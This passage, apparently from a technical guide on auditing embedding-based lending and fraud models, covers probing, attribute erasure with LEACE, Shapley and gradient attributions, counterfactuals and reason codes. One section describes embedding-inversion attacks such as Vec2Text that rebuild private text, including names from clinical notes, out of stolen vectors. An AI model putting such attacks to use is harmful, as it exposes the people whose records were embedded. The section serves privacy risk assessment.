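A probe that beats all these controls establishes that the property can be recovered from the vector, but not that anything downstream recovers it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed images to three models that handle both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was present. Simple probes on the models' internal states could also predict, in most cases with near-perfect accuracy, the colours, materials and number of objects that the question had nothing to do with. Even the models' output scores for possible one-word answers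 were often enough to predict the object's material and size, which the question did not mention. Training for general use puts little pressure on a network to discard information, so a lender should expect a rich embedding of spending to encode sex whether or not the loan decision depends on it.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. In the card-fraud vectors described earlier, a weighted sum found almost no fraud signal, but boosted trees found plenty. A probe can also fail because it defines the property differently from how the model encodes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested that the model did not store the board in a simple form.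 Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers probed instead for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the model encoded the board relative to the player. A lender might likewise fail to find income in pounds in a vector that encodes income relative to the neighbourhood.

Probes also find only what somebody thought to label. (Sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, are one response to this.)

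### Running the probe in reverse

If sex, occupation and postcode are correlated in the lender's data, a probe for sex may succeed because the embedding encodes occupation, and the lender can't tell this from the probe's accuracy. The lender also can't compare an accuracy of 0.85 for sex with 0.70 for occupation, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes.

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) proposes an *encoding probe*, which predicts the vector from a set of known properties rather than predicting properties from the vector. The auditor fits a regression with all the properties and records the *unexplained variance*, the share of variation in the vectors that the regression misses. The auditor then leaves out one property, refits, and records how much the unexplained variance rises. If occupation accounts for everything that sex could explain,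 leaving out sex does not raise the unexplained variance.

The team tried this on wav2vec2, a speech model. Leaving the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements out of the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. An ordinary probe might suggest instead that the model mainly encodes who is talking, because it identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Speaker identity dominated the top layers only in a version retrained to recognise speakers. In those layers, the regression explained almost nothing without it.

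The method still measures association, as Shen and colleagues point out, and its rankings depend on which properties the auditor includes and how detailed each description is. A further problem for explaining decisions is that a property that accounts for 1% of the variance in an embedding can still determine the score if the decision head gives that part a large weight.

### Rebuilding the input from the vector

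Probes recover one property at a time, but other methods can sometimes recover the whole input. The best-studied case is text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model called Vec2Text to guess the text behind an embedding. It embeds its guess with the original encoder, compares the result with the target embedding, revises the guess and repeats. With up to 50 rounds and a search over alternative guesses, it exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (tokens are words or pieces of words). From embeddings of short clinical notes with invented names inserted, it recovered 89% of the full names. It did much worse on longer passages, exactly recovering 8% of those averaging 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got similar scores on text like the training data.

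Newer commercial encoders are also vulnerable. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalization, with at most five rounds of correction. The figures for Mistral's encoder were 31.6% and 18.5%. The health prompts often followed stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of something, which may have made them easier to recover, so the 47.4% is not a recovery rate for medical records.

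The attacker in this experiment needs a stolen vector and the ability to send text to the encoder that produced it, which anyone can do if the encoder is commercial. Training took about two and a half days on five graphics cards. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two attacks that need less preparation. ALGEN works from a small number of leaked vectors, and Zero2Text needs only access to the encoder, without training or leaked examples.

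Adding random noise to stored vectors may help limit reconstruction. Morris and colleagues found a level of noise that cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value while reducing search quality by only 2%. However, the attack they tested did not account for the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that first learns to remove it.

These results matter most to companies that store embeddings of CVs, complaints or support messages. None of the attacks targeted a transaction encoder, and outsiders usually can't query a bank's private one, though staff and suppliers may be able to. Still, transaction vectors may not be inherently safer. CARTA's training, for instance, rewards its encoder for keeping enough information to rebuild the original record.

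Reconstructing text from an embedding is a poor way to find out what a customer wrote. When Vec2Text reconstructed one clinical note, it changed the name Rhona Arntson to Rhona Arpson. A reviewer who needs the original text should get it from the records, and treat a reconstruction as evidence of how much information can be recovered from the vector.

### Removing a property and counting the changes

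To find out whether a decision depends on a property, the auditor has to change something and check whether the decision changes. One way is to erase the property from the representation, rerun the decision head and count how many decisions change.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited representations.

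One of the six properties tested was whether a word begins a phrase. A probe detected this with 85% accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 59%. Erasing the property barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage done by erasure.

The experiment included two controls that any audit should copy or adapt. First, the team removed the same number of random directions, because any large edit can do damage. Erasing detailed parts of speech took 585 directions and cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%. Removing 585 random directions cut it to 56%, so almost half of the drop might come from the size of the edit. Second, the team gave the erased property back to the model as an extra input and retrained the final layer. For parts of speech,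 accuracy returned to 93%, which suggests the missing property explained the damage. For grammatical relations, it returned only to 74%, so the erasure had probably removed other things as well.

### LEACE on the four payments

A later method does the erasure in one step. *LEACE* (2023) contains a proof that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error, exactly when the average vector is the same in every group. It then gives the smallest linear edit that makes the averages equal:

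r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. W rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance, P picks out the part that is correlated with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a property with two values, the edit removes at most one direction, so it destroys far less unrelated information than removing hundreds would.

Suppose the four payments in the first section's payment model are equally common. The formula for erasing whether the device is new then reduces to replacing z₁ with z₁ − z₂ + 0.5 and setting z₂ to 0.5 for every payment.

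| Payment | Vector before | Vector after | Fraud probability before | Fraud probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount, known device | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Large amount, known device | (2, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Usual amount, new device | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Large amount, new device | (3, 2) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.38 |

Known and new devices now have the same average vector, (1.5, 0.5), as the theorem requires. With a threshold of 0.9, the system no longer stops the last payment, so one decision in four has changed. The test has correctly shown that the decision depends on the device.

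The table also shows both ways erasure misleads. The edit was meant to remove only the information about the device, but it also made the two payments from new devices identical, so the difference between a usual and a large amount is lost for them. Whether the device is new can also still be recovered perfectly from the first coordinate, which is 1.5 for a new device and 0.5 or 2.5 for a known one. Logistic regression can't detect this pattern, but a decision tree could with two splits.

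### The same two problems in real embeddings

He and colleagues found both effects when they applied LEACE to embeddings of face photographs, for 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders. They measured what remained with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with the property gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used for the erasure scored exactly 0.5, but the method guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence about new data. On new faces, linear probes scored about 0.54 to 0.55, while small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 because nearly all of the information had survived in nonlinear form.

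In the hospital example, the erased property was correlated with the task. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the property was the presence of a chest tube, which treats a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731. An auditor can't take that drop as a measure of how far the classifier had relied on tubes, because the edit also removed part of the evidence for the disease. Even after the edit, an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

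Suppose women repay loans more often than men in a lender's data, and the lender erases sex by making the average vectors equal. He and colleagues prove that any weighted-sum score that still predicts repayment must then differ on average between men and women with the same repayment outcome. They propose equalising the averages separately among those who repaid and those who defaulted. In the hospital data, this brought the AUROC for the lung back up to 0.865 and left about as much information on tubes as ordinary LEACE had. The method needs enough labelled examples of every combination of sex and outcome, which can be hard to find for a rare outcome like default.

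The result also depends on where the auditor makes the edit. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers than the one they edited. Similarly, erasing information about sex from a finished embedding tests whether the decision head relies on it after that point. The erasure doesn't undo anything the encoder has already computed using sex-related patterns.

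### Changing the representation directly

An auditor can also shift a vector from one group toward the other and see whether the decision changes. The simplest way is to add or subtract the difference between the groups' average vectors. This can be more informative than erasure, because the auditor tests the decision for an applicant of the other sex rather than one of no particular sex.

The shifted vector may represent a different case from the intended one. In the payment model, the average vector is (1, 0) for known devices and (2, 1) for new ones, a difference of (1, 1). Subtracting this difference from the stopped payment's vector, (3, 2), gives (2, 1). This lowers the fraud probability from 0.98 to 0.73, and the system would let the payment through. That is the right decision for the same large payment on a known device, but that payment has the vector (2, 0) and a fraud probability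 of 0.27. The vector (2, 1) belongs to a smaller payment, one standard deviation above usual, on a device that is still new.

Nobody would notice this by looking at a model with 256 coordinates. Altering the input and running the encoder again, where possible, is a useful check on any edit to the vector.

### An audit of a protected attribute

A hypothetical lender's model approves or refuses loans using an embedding of each applicant's transactions. The model has no field for a particular binary protected attribute. An auditor tests 10,000 applicants who were not in any training sample and uses LEACE to erase linear information about the attribute from their embeddings.

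| Measurement | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class rate | 0.60 | Guessing the larger group gets 4,000 applicants wrong |
| Probe on the embedding | 0.85 | The attribute is recoverable, with 1,500 errors |
| Same probe, random labels | 0.59 | No sign that labels leaked from training to test |
| Same classifier, raw inputs | 0.84 | Almost all of this information was already accessible in the inputs |
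| Decisions changed by erasure | 0.4% | 40 decisions depended on what the edit removed |

The lender can conclude from these figures that its embedding encodes the attribute, and that leaving the field out of the inputs did not hide it. It has no reason to blame the encoder, which beat the raw inputs by only one point. The lender can also report that one edit meant to remove the attribute in linear form changed few decisions, but it can't conclude from this that the model ignores the attribute.

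The 0.4% figure needs several checks before anyone relies on it. Removing a random direction might change 0.3% of decisions, in which case the 40 changed decisions are close to what any edit would produce. The auditor should also train new probes, including a nonlinear one, on the erased vectors and test them on other applicants. If the nonlinear probe still reaches 0.80 and the decision head is a set of boosted trees, the head may be using the attribute in a form that the edit did not remove. If the head is a weighted sum, the result is more informative, because LEACE gives both groups the same average log-odds, at least on the data used to fit it. Few changed decisions would then suggest that the two groups' averages were already close, or that few applicants were near the threshold.

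Who the 40 people are also matters. Suppose the smaller group has 4,000 applicants and the lender refused 800 of them. If all 40 changes are from refusal to approval in that group, the edit reversed one in twenty of its refusals, which is much harder to dismiss than 0.4%. If the changes are spread evenly over both groups and both directions, they look more like noise around the threshold.

These results leave open the role of *proxies*, ordinary facts such as postcode, occupation or shopping habits that correlate with the attribute. The 0.84 on raw inputs shows that the data contain many of them, at least in combination. Erasure can't separate a proxy from the attribute, because it removes whatever part of the proxy lines up with the group difference. If erasure had changed 10% of decisions, the lender still would not know whether the model was responding to the attribute or to income. The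 low figure doesn't rule out the influence of proxies either. Some may survive erasure in nonlinear form, and others may bypass the embedding, for example if the decision head receives the postcode as a separate input or if a fixed rule refuses certain occupations after the model has run.

The lender can check for the effect of proxies by comparing the two groups' approval rates, and their error rates among people who later repaid or defaulted. This requires labels for the attribute but no access to the vector. If the lender approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, it has a disparity to explain, even though erasing the attribute changed only 40 decisions.

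## Tracing a risk score back to its inputs

A customer whose payment a bank has stopped wants to know which facts produced the score, which comparing approval rates across thousands of applicants doesn't show. An attribution helps only if it divides the score among things the customer recognises, such as the amount, the merchant or the device. Some analyses trace the score back only as far as the embedding.

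### Why the columns of an embedding explain so little

A common design feeds an embedding into boosted trees, as in the CARTA fraud test. Standard software can attribute the score to the trees' inputs, but those inputs are the embedding's columns. *Integrating SAINT with Tree-Based Models* (2026) tested this design for predicting which employees will leave. Trees that used the original data relied most on marital status, job level and work-life balance. When the trees used embeddings from a neural network called SAINT, the attributions pointed to abstract columns, which gave little direct insight. *Reciprocal Co-Training (RCT)* (2026) describes a random forest that used clinical variables alongside a compressed language-model embedding. In one version, 14 of the 20 most influential features came from the embedding, and the top one was labeled only "PC2".

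Sometimes no input column stands out. In *The power of context* (2026), a random forest used the embeddings of Hindi near-synonyms to classify them by origin, and even the most influential dimension moved the output by no more than 0.10. If a bank's risk model gave a similar result, the bank would have no main reason to give for its decision.

An analyst can trace a risk score back to its inputs by treating the encoder and the decision head as one function. If *e* is the encoder and *h* the head, the function to explain is f(x) = h(e(x)), where *x* is the original payment record. The analyst changes the amount in the record, reruns both parts and measures how the score changes. *Interpreting Manifolds and Graph Neural Embeddings from Internet of Things Traffic Flows* (2026) applies this method to an encoder for network traffic, replacing input features with background values and measuring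 how each embedding coordinate changes. The same method can explain a risk score once the head is added after the encoder.

Methods that use gradients (the slope of the output with respect to each input) can fail when an input is a code that selects a row from a table of learned values. In *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP* (2026), a model forecast wind power from data that included a site number. The software gave the site number no credit because a number used only to select a row has no gradient. Summing the gradients over the selected row fixed this. Payment models use merchant and country codes in the same way, so a zero beside "merchant" may only mean that the merchant code has no gradient.

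### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For input *i* out of *n* inputs, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the others have *reference* values, which stand for the case being compared. This amounts to switching the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averaging each input's effect over every possible order.

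The payment in the worked example is a large amount (a = 2) on a new device (d = 1). Its log-odds are 4, compared with −3 for a usual amount on a known device (a = 0, d = 0), so a difference of 7 has to be divided between the amount and the device. If the amount changes first, it adds 2 and the device then adds 5. If the device changes first, it adds 1 and the amount then adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4 for the amount and (5 + 1)/2 = 3 for the device.

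*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) lists the four properties that together determine this formula. The values add up to the whole difference (efficiency), inputs with identical effects get equal values (symmetry), an input that never affects the output gets zero (dummy), and when two models are added together, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two models (additivity). None of these properties determines which reference to use.

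*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) favors log-odds over probabilities because lenders usually fit their models on that scale. On the probability scale, the amount would get 0.54 and the device 0.39. The order is the same here but could differ in other cases, so the bank should record which scale it used.

An exact calculation for n inputs needs 2ⁿ combinations. The 21 attributes that TREASURE uses for a single transaction would require about 2.1 million, before counting any history. Software such as KernelSHAP instead samples combinations and fits a weighted regression to the results. The sampling adds random error, so two runs on the same payment can differ slightly.

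### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients divide the same difference by following a straight line from the reference *r* to the actual case *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + t(x − r)) dt

*t* runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual case. The integral is the average slope for input *i* along the line, and the formula multiplies it by the change in that input. In the payment model, the slope is 1 + 2d for the amount and 1 + 2a for the device. Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), these slopes average 2 and 3, so the amount gets 2 × 2 = 4 and the device gets 1 × 3 = 3.

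Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here because the model's only interaction is the product a × d. If the encoder used a² × d instead, Shapley values would still split that term equally, but integrated gradients would give two-thirds of it to the amount. The line also passes through a device that is half new. No such device exists, so the training data did not constrain the score at that point, but the gradient there still counts toward the average.

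### The reference can change the main reason

If the bank instead compares the payment with a moderately large one on a known device (a = 1, d = 0), the reference log-odds are now −2, which leaves 6 to divide between the amount and the device. The amount adds 1 if it changes first and 3 if it changes second, so it gets the average, 2. The device adds 3 or 5, so it gets 4. The device is now the main reason, although neither the model nor the payment has changed.

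| Reference | Log-odds at reference | Difference to divide | Amount | New device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount, known device | −3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Moderately large amount, known device | −2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average over the four payments in the original example | −0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

All three rows are correct because each answers a different question. A customer who asks why this payment looked worse than their normal ones needs the top row. A customer who asks why the bank stopped it when a fairly large payment went through last week needs the middle row.

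*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus et al., 2026) compares eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in missing inputs. Some use one fixed reference, such as all zeros or the average case, and others draw values from past data. *Marginal* sampling ignores how the missing inputs relate to the known ones, so it can produce impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Conditional* sampling keeps to plausible combinations, but it can give credit to an input the model doesn't use because that input is correlated with one it does use.

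That last problem is serious for lenders. If a lender's model uses income but not postcode, conditional sampling can still attribute part of the score to postcode, because postcode helps predict income. The lender may then give postcode as a reason for refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official commentary on Regulation B, which limits the reasons given for a credit score to factors the system actually scored. Marginal sampling or a real reference case is safer for this purpose, as long as someone checks for absurd combinations of inputs.

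Approved applicants are a sensible reference for explaining a credit refusal, since the refused applicant wants to know how they differed from people who got the loan. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) averages the attributions over several approved applicants, with weights that sum to one. It also warns that attributions can add up exactly and still rest on a badly chosen reference. A vector of zeros is a poor default reference for an embedding model because it may not correspond to any customer.

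The company should choose the reference before it looks at individual cases. Otherwise it could try several and report whichever reason is least awkward. Each explanation needs a record of:

- the reference case, or the rule for selecting reference cases, with their dates and weights
- the model version and the output scale
- the attribution method, the number of samples and the random seed
- the way the company grouped the inputs

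*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a fuller reporting checklist for methods that divide a score into a sum.

### Grouping fields and past events

Suppose a bank stores the amount twice, in pounds and in the cardholder's own currency, and the model averages the two. Every real payment gets the same score as before. But with the usual payment as the reference, the two amount fields get 2 each and the device still gets 3, so the duplicate column makes the device the top reason. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves a related inconsistency in Shapley values when one feature largely repeats another.

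The analyst can restore the 4 and 3 by treating both amount fields as one block and switching them from reference to actual value together. But the analyst has to define the blocks before calculating, because adding up the values of individual fields afterwards can give a different answer. Suppose a model adds 6 to the log-odds only when the amount is large, the device is new *and* the delivery address is new. Treated separately, the three fields get 2 each, so device and address add up to 4. If device and address form one block, that block gets 3 and the amount gets 3.

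Inputs from transaction histories also need to be grouped by event. *TimeSHAP* (2020) extends KernelSHAP to sequence models. It can attribute a score to a feature across the whole history, to a past event with all its features, or to one feature of one event, such as the amount of the third-last payment. The fraud-detection company Feedzai used it on a model that detects account takeovers. Fraud analysts confirmed from the explanations that the model had learned a typical pattern of enrolment, then login, then transaction.

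Event-level explanations are usually the ones reviewers can act on, because reviewers can look up a specific event, such as a login at 03:12. Producing one requires deciding what to put in place of a removed event. Deleting a login changes the time between the events around it, and the model may respond to that change. Replacing the login with an ordinary one from the same customer avoids this problem, but the explanation then compares the event with a normal login rather than with no login at all.

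### What would have changed the decision

Counterfactual explanations don't need a rule for dividing an interaction between inputs. Suppose the bank sends a payment to an analyst when its fraud probability exceeds 0.5, a lower threshold than the 0.9 at which it stops payments in the earlier example. On a known device, the same payment has a probability of 0.27, which is below both thresholds. On the new device, the log-odds are 3a − 2, so the payment avoids review if *a*, the number of standard deviations above the customer's usual spending, is below about 0.67. For a customer who usually spends £50, with a standard deviation of £30, this means a payment under about £70 instead of the actual £110. A payment under about £92 would have avoided being stopped but could still have been reviewed, so a counterfactual has to specify the action avoided as well as the change.

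Many methods look for the *nearest* case with a different outcome, and which case is nearest depends on how they measure distance. Replacing the device changes *d* by 1 and reducing the amount changes *a* by 1.33, so replacing the device seems the smaller change. But the model doesn't determine how to weight these changes, and if the analyst counts a change of device double, reducing the amount becomes the smaller one.

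A change also has to be feasible. The customer can pay from a phone the bank already recognizes or buy something cheaper, but can't change their age or undo last month's purchases. Changing one input can also change others. A higher income lowers the ratio of debt to income, and removing one large purchase alters the 30-day average. The analyst should therefore edit the underlying record and recompute everything that depends on it before running the encoder. Fraud teams also need to be careful about what they disclose, since a message that payments under £70 go through is just as useful to a thief.

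The embedding has continuous coordinates and is easy to search, but a change found there may match no real customer, and the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The payment's vector is (3, 2), and the nearest vector with a probability of 0.5 is (2.2, 0.4), which corresponds to a large payment on a device that is one-fifth new. Doubling the scale of z₂ and halving its weight leaves every score unchanged, but the nearest vector becomes (1, 1) in the original units. No combination of amount and device, even a fractionally new device, can produce that vector. A search in the embedding can therefore only suggest changes to try in the actual record.

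### Four ways to test an explanation

In a deletion test, the analyst replaces the inputs with reference values, starting with the highest-ranked input, and checks that the score changes quickly. With the usual payment as the reference, resetting the amount lowers the log-odds by 6 and resetting the device lowers them by 5, which supports ranking the amount first. With the moderately large payment as the reference, the reductions are 3 for the amount and 5 for the device, so the device should rank first. The test can expose a ranking that doesn't match the model, but it can't justify the choice of reference, because each ranking passes when tested with its own reference.

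Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use a version that tracks how uncertain the model becomes as inputs disappear, and another that adds them back. Their tests covered logistic regression and boosted trees, not embedding models. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found no version of Shapley values that did best on every measure. The one that compares a case with others that received a chosen kind of output did best when adding inputs back, with 0.95 out of 1, but was the least stable under small changes. Comparing a refused applicant with those who passed is a comparison of this kind, so a lender that uses it should look closely at stability. (The study also tried the versions on fraud analysts.)

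**Stability.** The analyst changes the case slightly and compares the change in the attributions with the change in the score. Raising the amount from 2 to 2.1 moves the log-odds from 4 to 4.3 and the attributions from 4 and 3 to 4.2 and 3.1. Both changes are small, which is reassuring. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which nearly identical inputs received very different explanations although the prediction stayed the same, and considers this worse than no explanation. That seems too strong for an internal check, where instability is a useful warning, but it is a fair objection to sending such explanations to customers. The explanation should change when the input crosses a real jump in the model, so the analyst has to look at the score as well.

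If Shapley values and integrated gradients rank the inputs differently, someone needs to find out why before the bank gives a reason. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because different methods can agree simply when the model is close to linear. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that methods satisfying three common conditions and a technical smoothness condition give nearly the same answer for such models. Two methods may also share a bad reference. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, found that no method was best in all conditions and recommends choosing by measured accuracy rather than reputation.

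**Randomised weights.** The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones and explains the same case again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. Taimeskhanov and Garreau mention that some methods for images failed a test of this sort. In the payment model, changing the head's weights from 1 and 2 to 2 and −1 changes the attributions from 4 and 3 to 3 and 1. The amount still ranks first, so a reviewer who saw only the ranked reasons would miss the change. The test therefore needs the attribution values, not just their ranking, and many cases.

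### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The NVIDIA FLARE fraud paper describes its gradient-based attributions as faithful and suitable for regulated finance, but several theorems make that hard to accept as a general claim.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can be used to infer how a model behaves near a case, for example whether a higher income would raise the score. If the model could be any of a moderately rich class of functions, which includes ordinary neural networks, no rule for inferring this from the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The result covers attribution methods that are *complete*, meaning the parts add up to the difference from the reference, and *linear*, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature gets what it would get on its own. Shapley values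 and integrated gradients have both properties.

To see why, consider a risk score with one input, monthly transactions. The score climbs steadily as transactions go from 0 to 40, then falls slightly. Completeness forces the input's attribution to equal f(x) − f(r), the output at the case minus the output at the reference. A customer with 45 transactions therefore has a large positive attribution against a reference of 0, yet one more transaction would lower the score. The attribution measures the difference from 0 transactions, so it doesn't answer the customer's question about how a small change from 45 would affect the score.

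To check whether this result holds beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably.

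The proposed remedy is to define the question and then query the model. For a model with ten features, under an assumption about how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects found. Ant International reports that a score takes 47 milliseconds, so running the queries one at a time would take about 16 minutes. A bank can do this to answer a complaint, but not for every payment.

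The theorem is consistent with the accounting statement "The amount contributed 4 of the 7 points separating this payment from your usual one". That statement doesn't imply that a slightly smaller amount would have lowered the score, though this happens to be true in this model. The accounting can therefore support reason codes, but advice to customers should be based on querying the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. In the paper's example, income can rank first in about half of 20 retrainings with different random seeds, and the ratio of debt to income in the other half. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its solution is to average the attributions over at least 25 models and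 report a tie where the models disagree.

Averaging is a good way to describe what the data support, but a doubtful way to explain a refusal, because one particular model made the decision and EU law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". The theorem also concerns rankings for a whole model, so its effect on an individual notice needs a separate check. A lender could explain the decision using the model that made it, then use the retrained models to check whether the top two reasons are nearly tied. If they are, the lender should give both.

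*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if the models that could have produced it form a less complex set than the one an outsider started with. Under that definition, Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. Both become informative if the outsider also knows that the model is simple enough, such as a shallow tree or a function whose output can't change too fast. Guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case can also make it informative.

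Günther and colleagues doubt that current methods could satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act without additions like these. Their standard is demanding for a customer, who may care about one decision rather than the function behind it, but about right for an auditor who receives explanations without access to the model.

Researchers disagree about what should replace current methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau would drop most of the usual conditions and build attributions from very simple functions. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) consider Shapley values to provably lack rigor for feature attribution, and they review methods based on formal logic. These methods have to reason about the model itself, which is much harder for a transformer with billions of parameters than for a small decision tree.

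### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a decision even when the decision is wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask whether a person could use the explanation to get the decision overturned. They distinguish contesting a decision from *recourse*, where the person accepts the decision and looks for a way to get a better one next time.

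The three German researchers distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. It can be wrong about the fact that matters to the lender, such as whether this person would repay, or about what the person's recorded features justify, given the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept. They then consider three popular kinds of explanation, combining each with a common-sense rule that they assume, in the applicant's favour, is correct.

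A lender might refuse an applicant and give the counterfactual explanation that £10 more in monthly income would have meant approval. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. If so, the model has made a mistake on one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which one. Perhaps the lender should have refused both.

The same gap appears with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around a case. If LIME implausibly indicates that a higher income lowers the chance of approval, some probability nearby is wrong, but the decision may still be right. Anchors, which are rules that keep the decision the same for most similar cases, can likewise show that a nearby decision is wrong without showing which applicant received it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove their conclusion only for these three methods, though they expect it to extend to others.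 They mention Shapley values only in a footnote, where they dismiss one variant because it depends on cases too far from the applicant.

They propose three kinds of evidence that *can* justify a reversal:

- **Conflicting models.** The lender retrains its model many times by the same process, changing only choices such as the random seed. If 30 of 100 equally good models approve the applicant and 70 refuse, at least 30 are wrong, whatever the correct answer is.
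- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that a recorded value is false, and the model gives a different decision with the true one.
- **Overruling evidence.** The applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model never considered, and it is strong enough to change the conclusion.

Wrong data is the most convincing of these arguments, because the lender can't reject it without doubting its own model. Conflicting models give a weaker case than the heading suggests. A 30–70 split shows that the decision was fragile and is a good reason for a person to review it, but the lender may still be right to refuse the applicant.

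Explanations still matter here, since customers can't correct a fact until someone tells them about it. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held on them and test the model with a limited number of alternative inputs, which they say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to do. For a model that uses transaction histories, the test would have to let customers correct or remove a past event, since they couldn't sensibly edit the embedding itself.

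### From attributions to reason codes

A reason code reduces all this to a phrase. Regulation B does not require a particular method for choosing reasons, so the lender must be able to defend the one it uses. A workable procedure has eight steps.

1. **Reproduce the decision.** Load the stored inputs, model version and threshold, and confirm that the score comes out the same. If it doesn't, any explanation would describe a different decision.
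2. **Set the reference and the blocks.** Use the ones fixed in advance for this type of decision.
3. **Attribute the score through the whole model**, from the original fields and events to the log-odds.
4. **Rank the blocks that pushed toward the adverse outcome.** Leave out those that helped the applicant, however large they are.
5. **Find the fact inside each block.** As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out, a large value for "revolving credit" doesn't reveal whether the problem was high use of the credit, a high balance or a low limit. Changing each field separately and rerunning the model helps to tell them apart.
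6. **Choose the wording.** The phrase should describe the applicant's own circumstances and be specific enough to check, such as "four cash advances in a week".
7. **Test the wording.** Replace the facts it mentions with reference values and see whether the score improves as the phrase implies. Repeat the ranking with other reasonable references and, where possible, retrained models.
8. **Store the result** with the attributions, the reference and the tests, so that a validator can repeat the work.

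The message proposed earlier for the stopped payment passes step 7 because neither the large amount nor the new device reaches the 0.9 threshold on its own.

When two reasons are nearly tied for the last place in a credit notice, the lender shouldn't choose between them by which is more comfortable to disclose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that the reasons need to be faithful partly because the notices are meant to discourage discrimination. A lender free to pick among plausible reasons could cite an innocuous one when it had really refused credit because of a protected characteristic. Broad blocks create the same risk, because a code such as "purchase history" could cover shopping habits that stand in for religion or sex. If the earlier probes found such a characteristic in the embedding, the validator should examine step 5 for that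 block before the lender uses the code.

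## Checking decisions that rest on similarity

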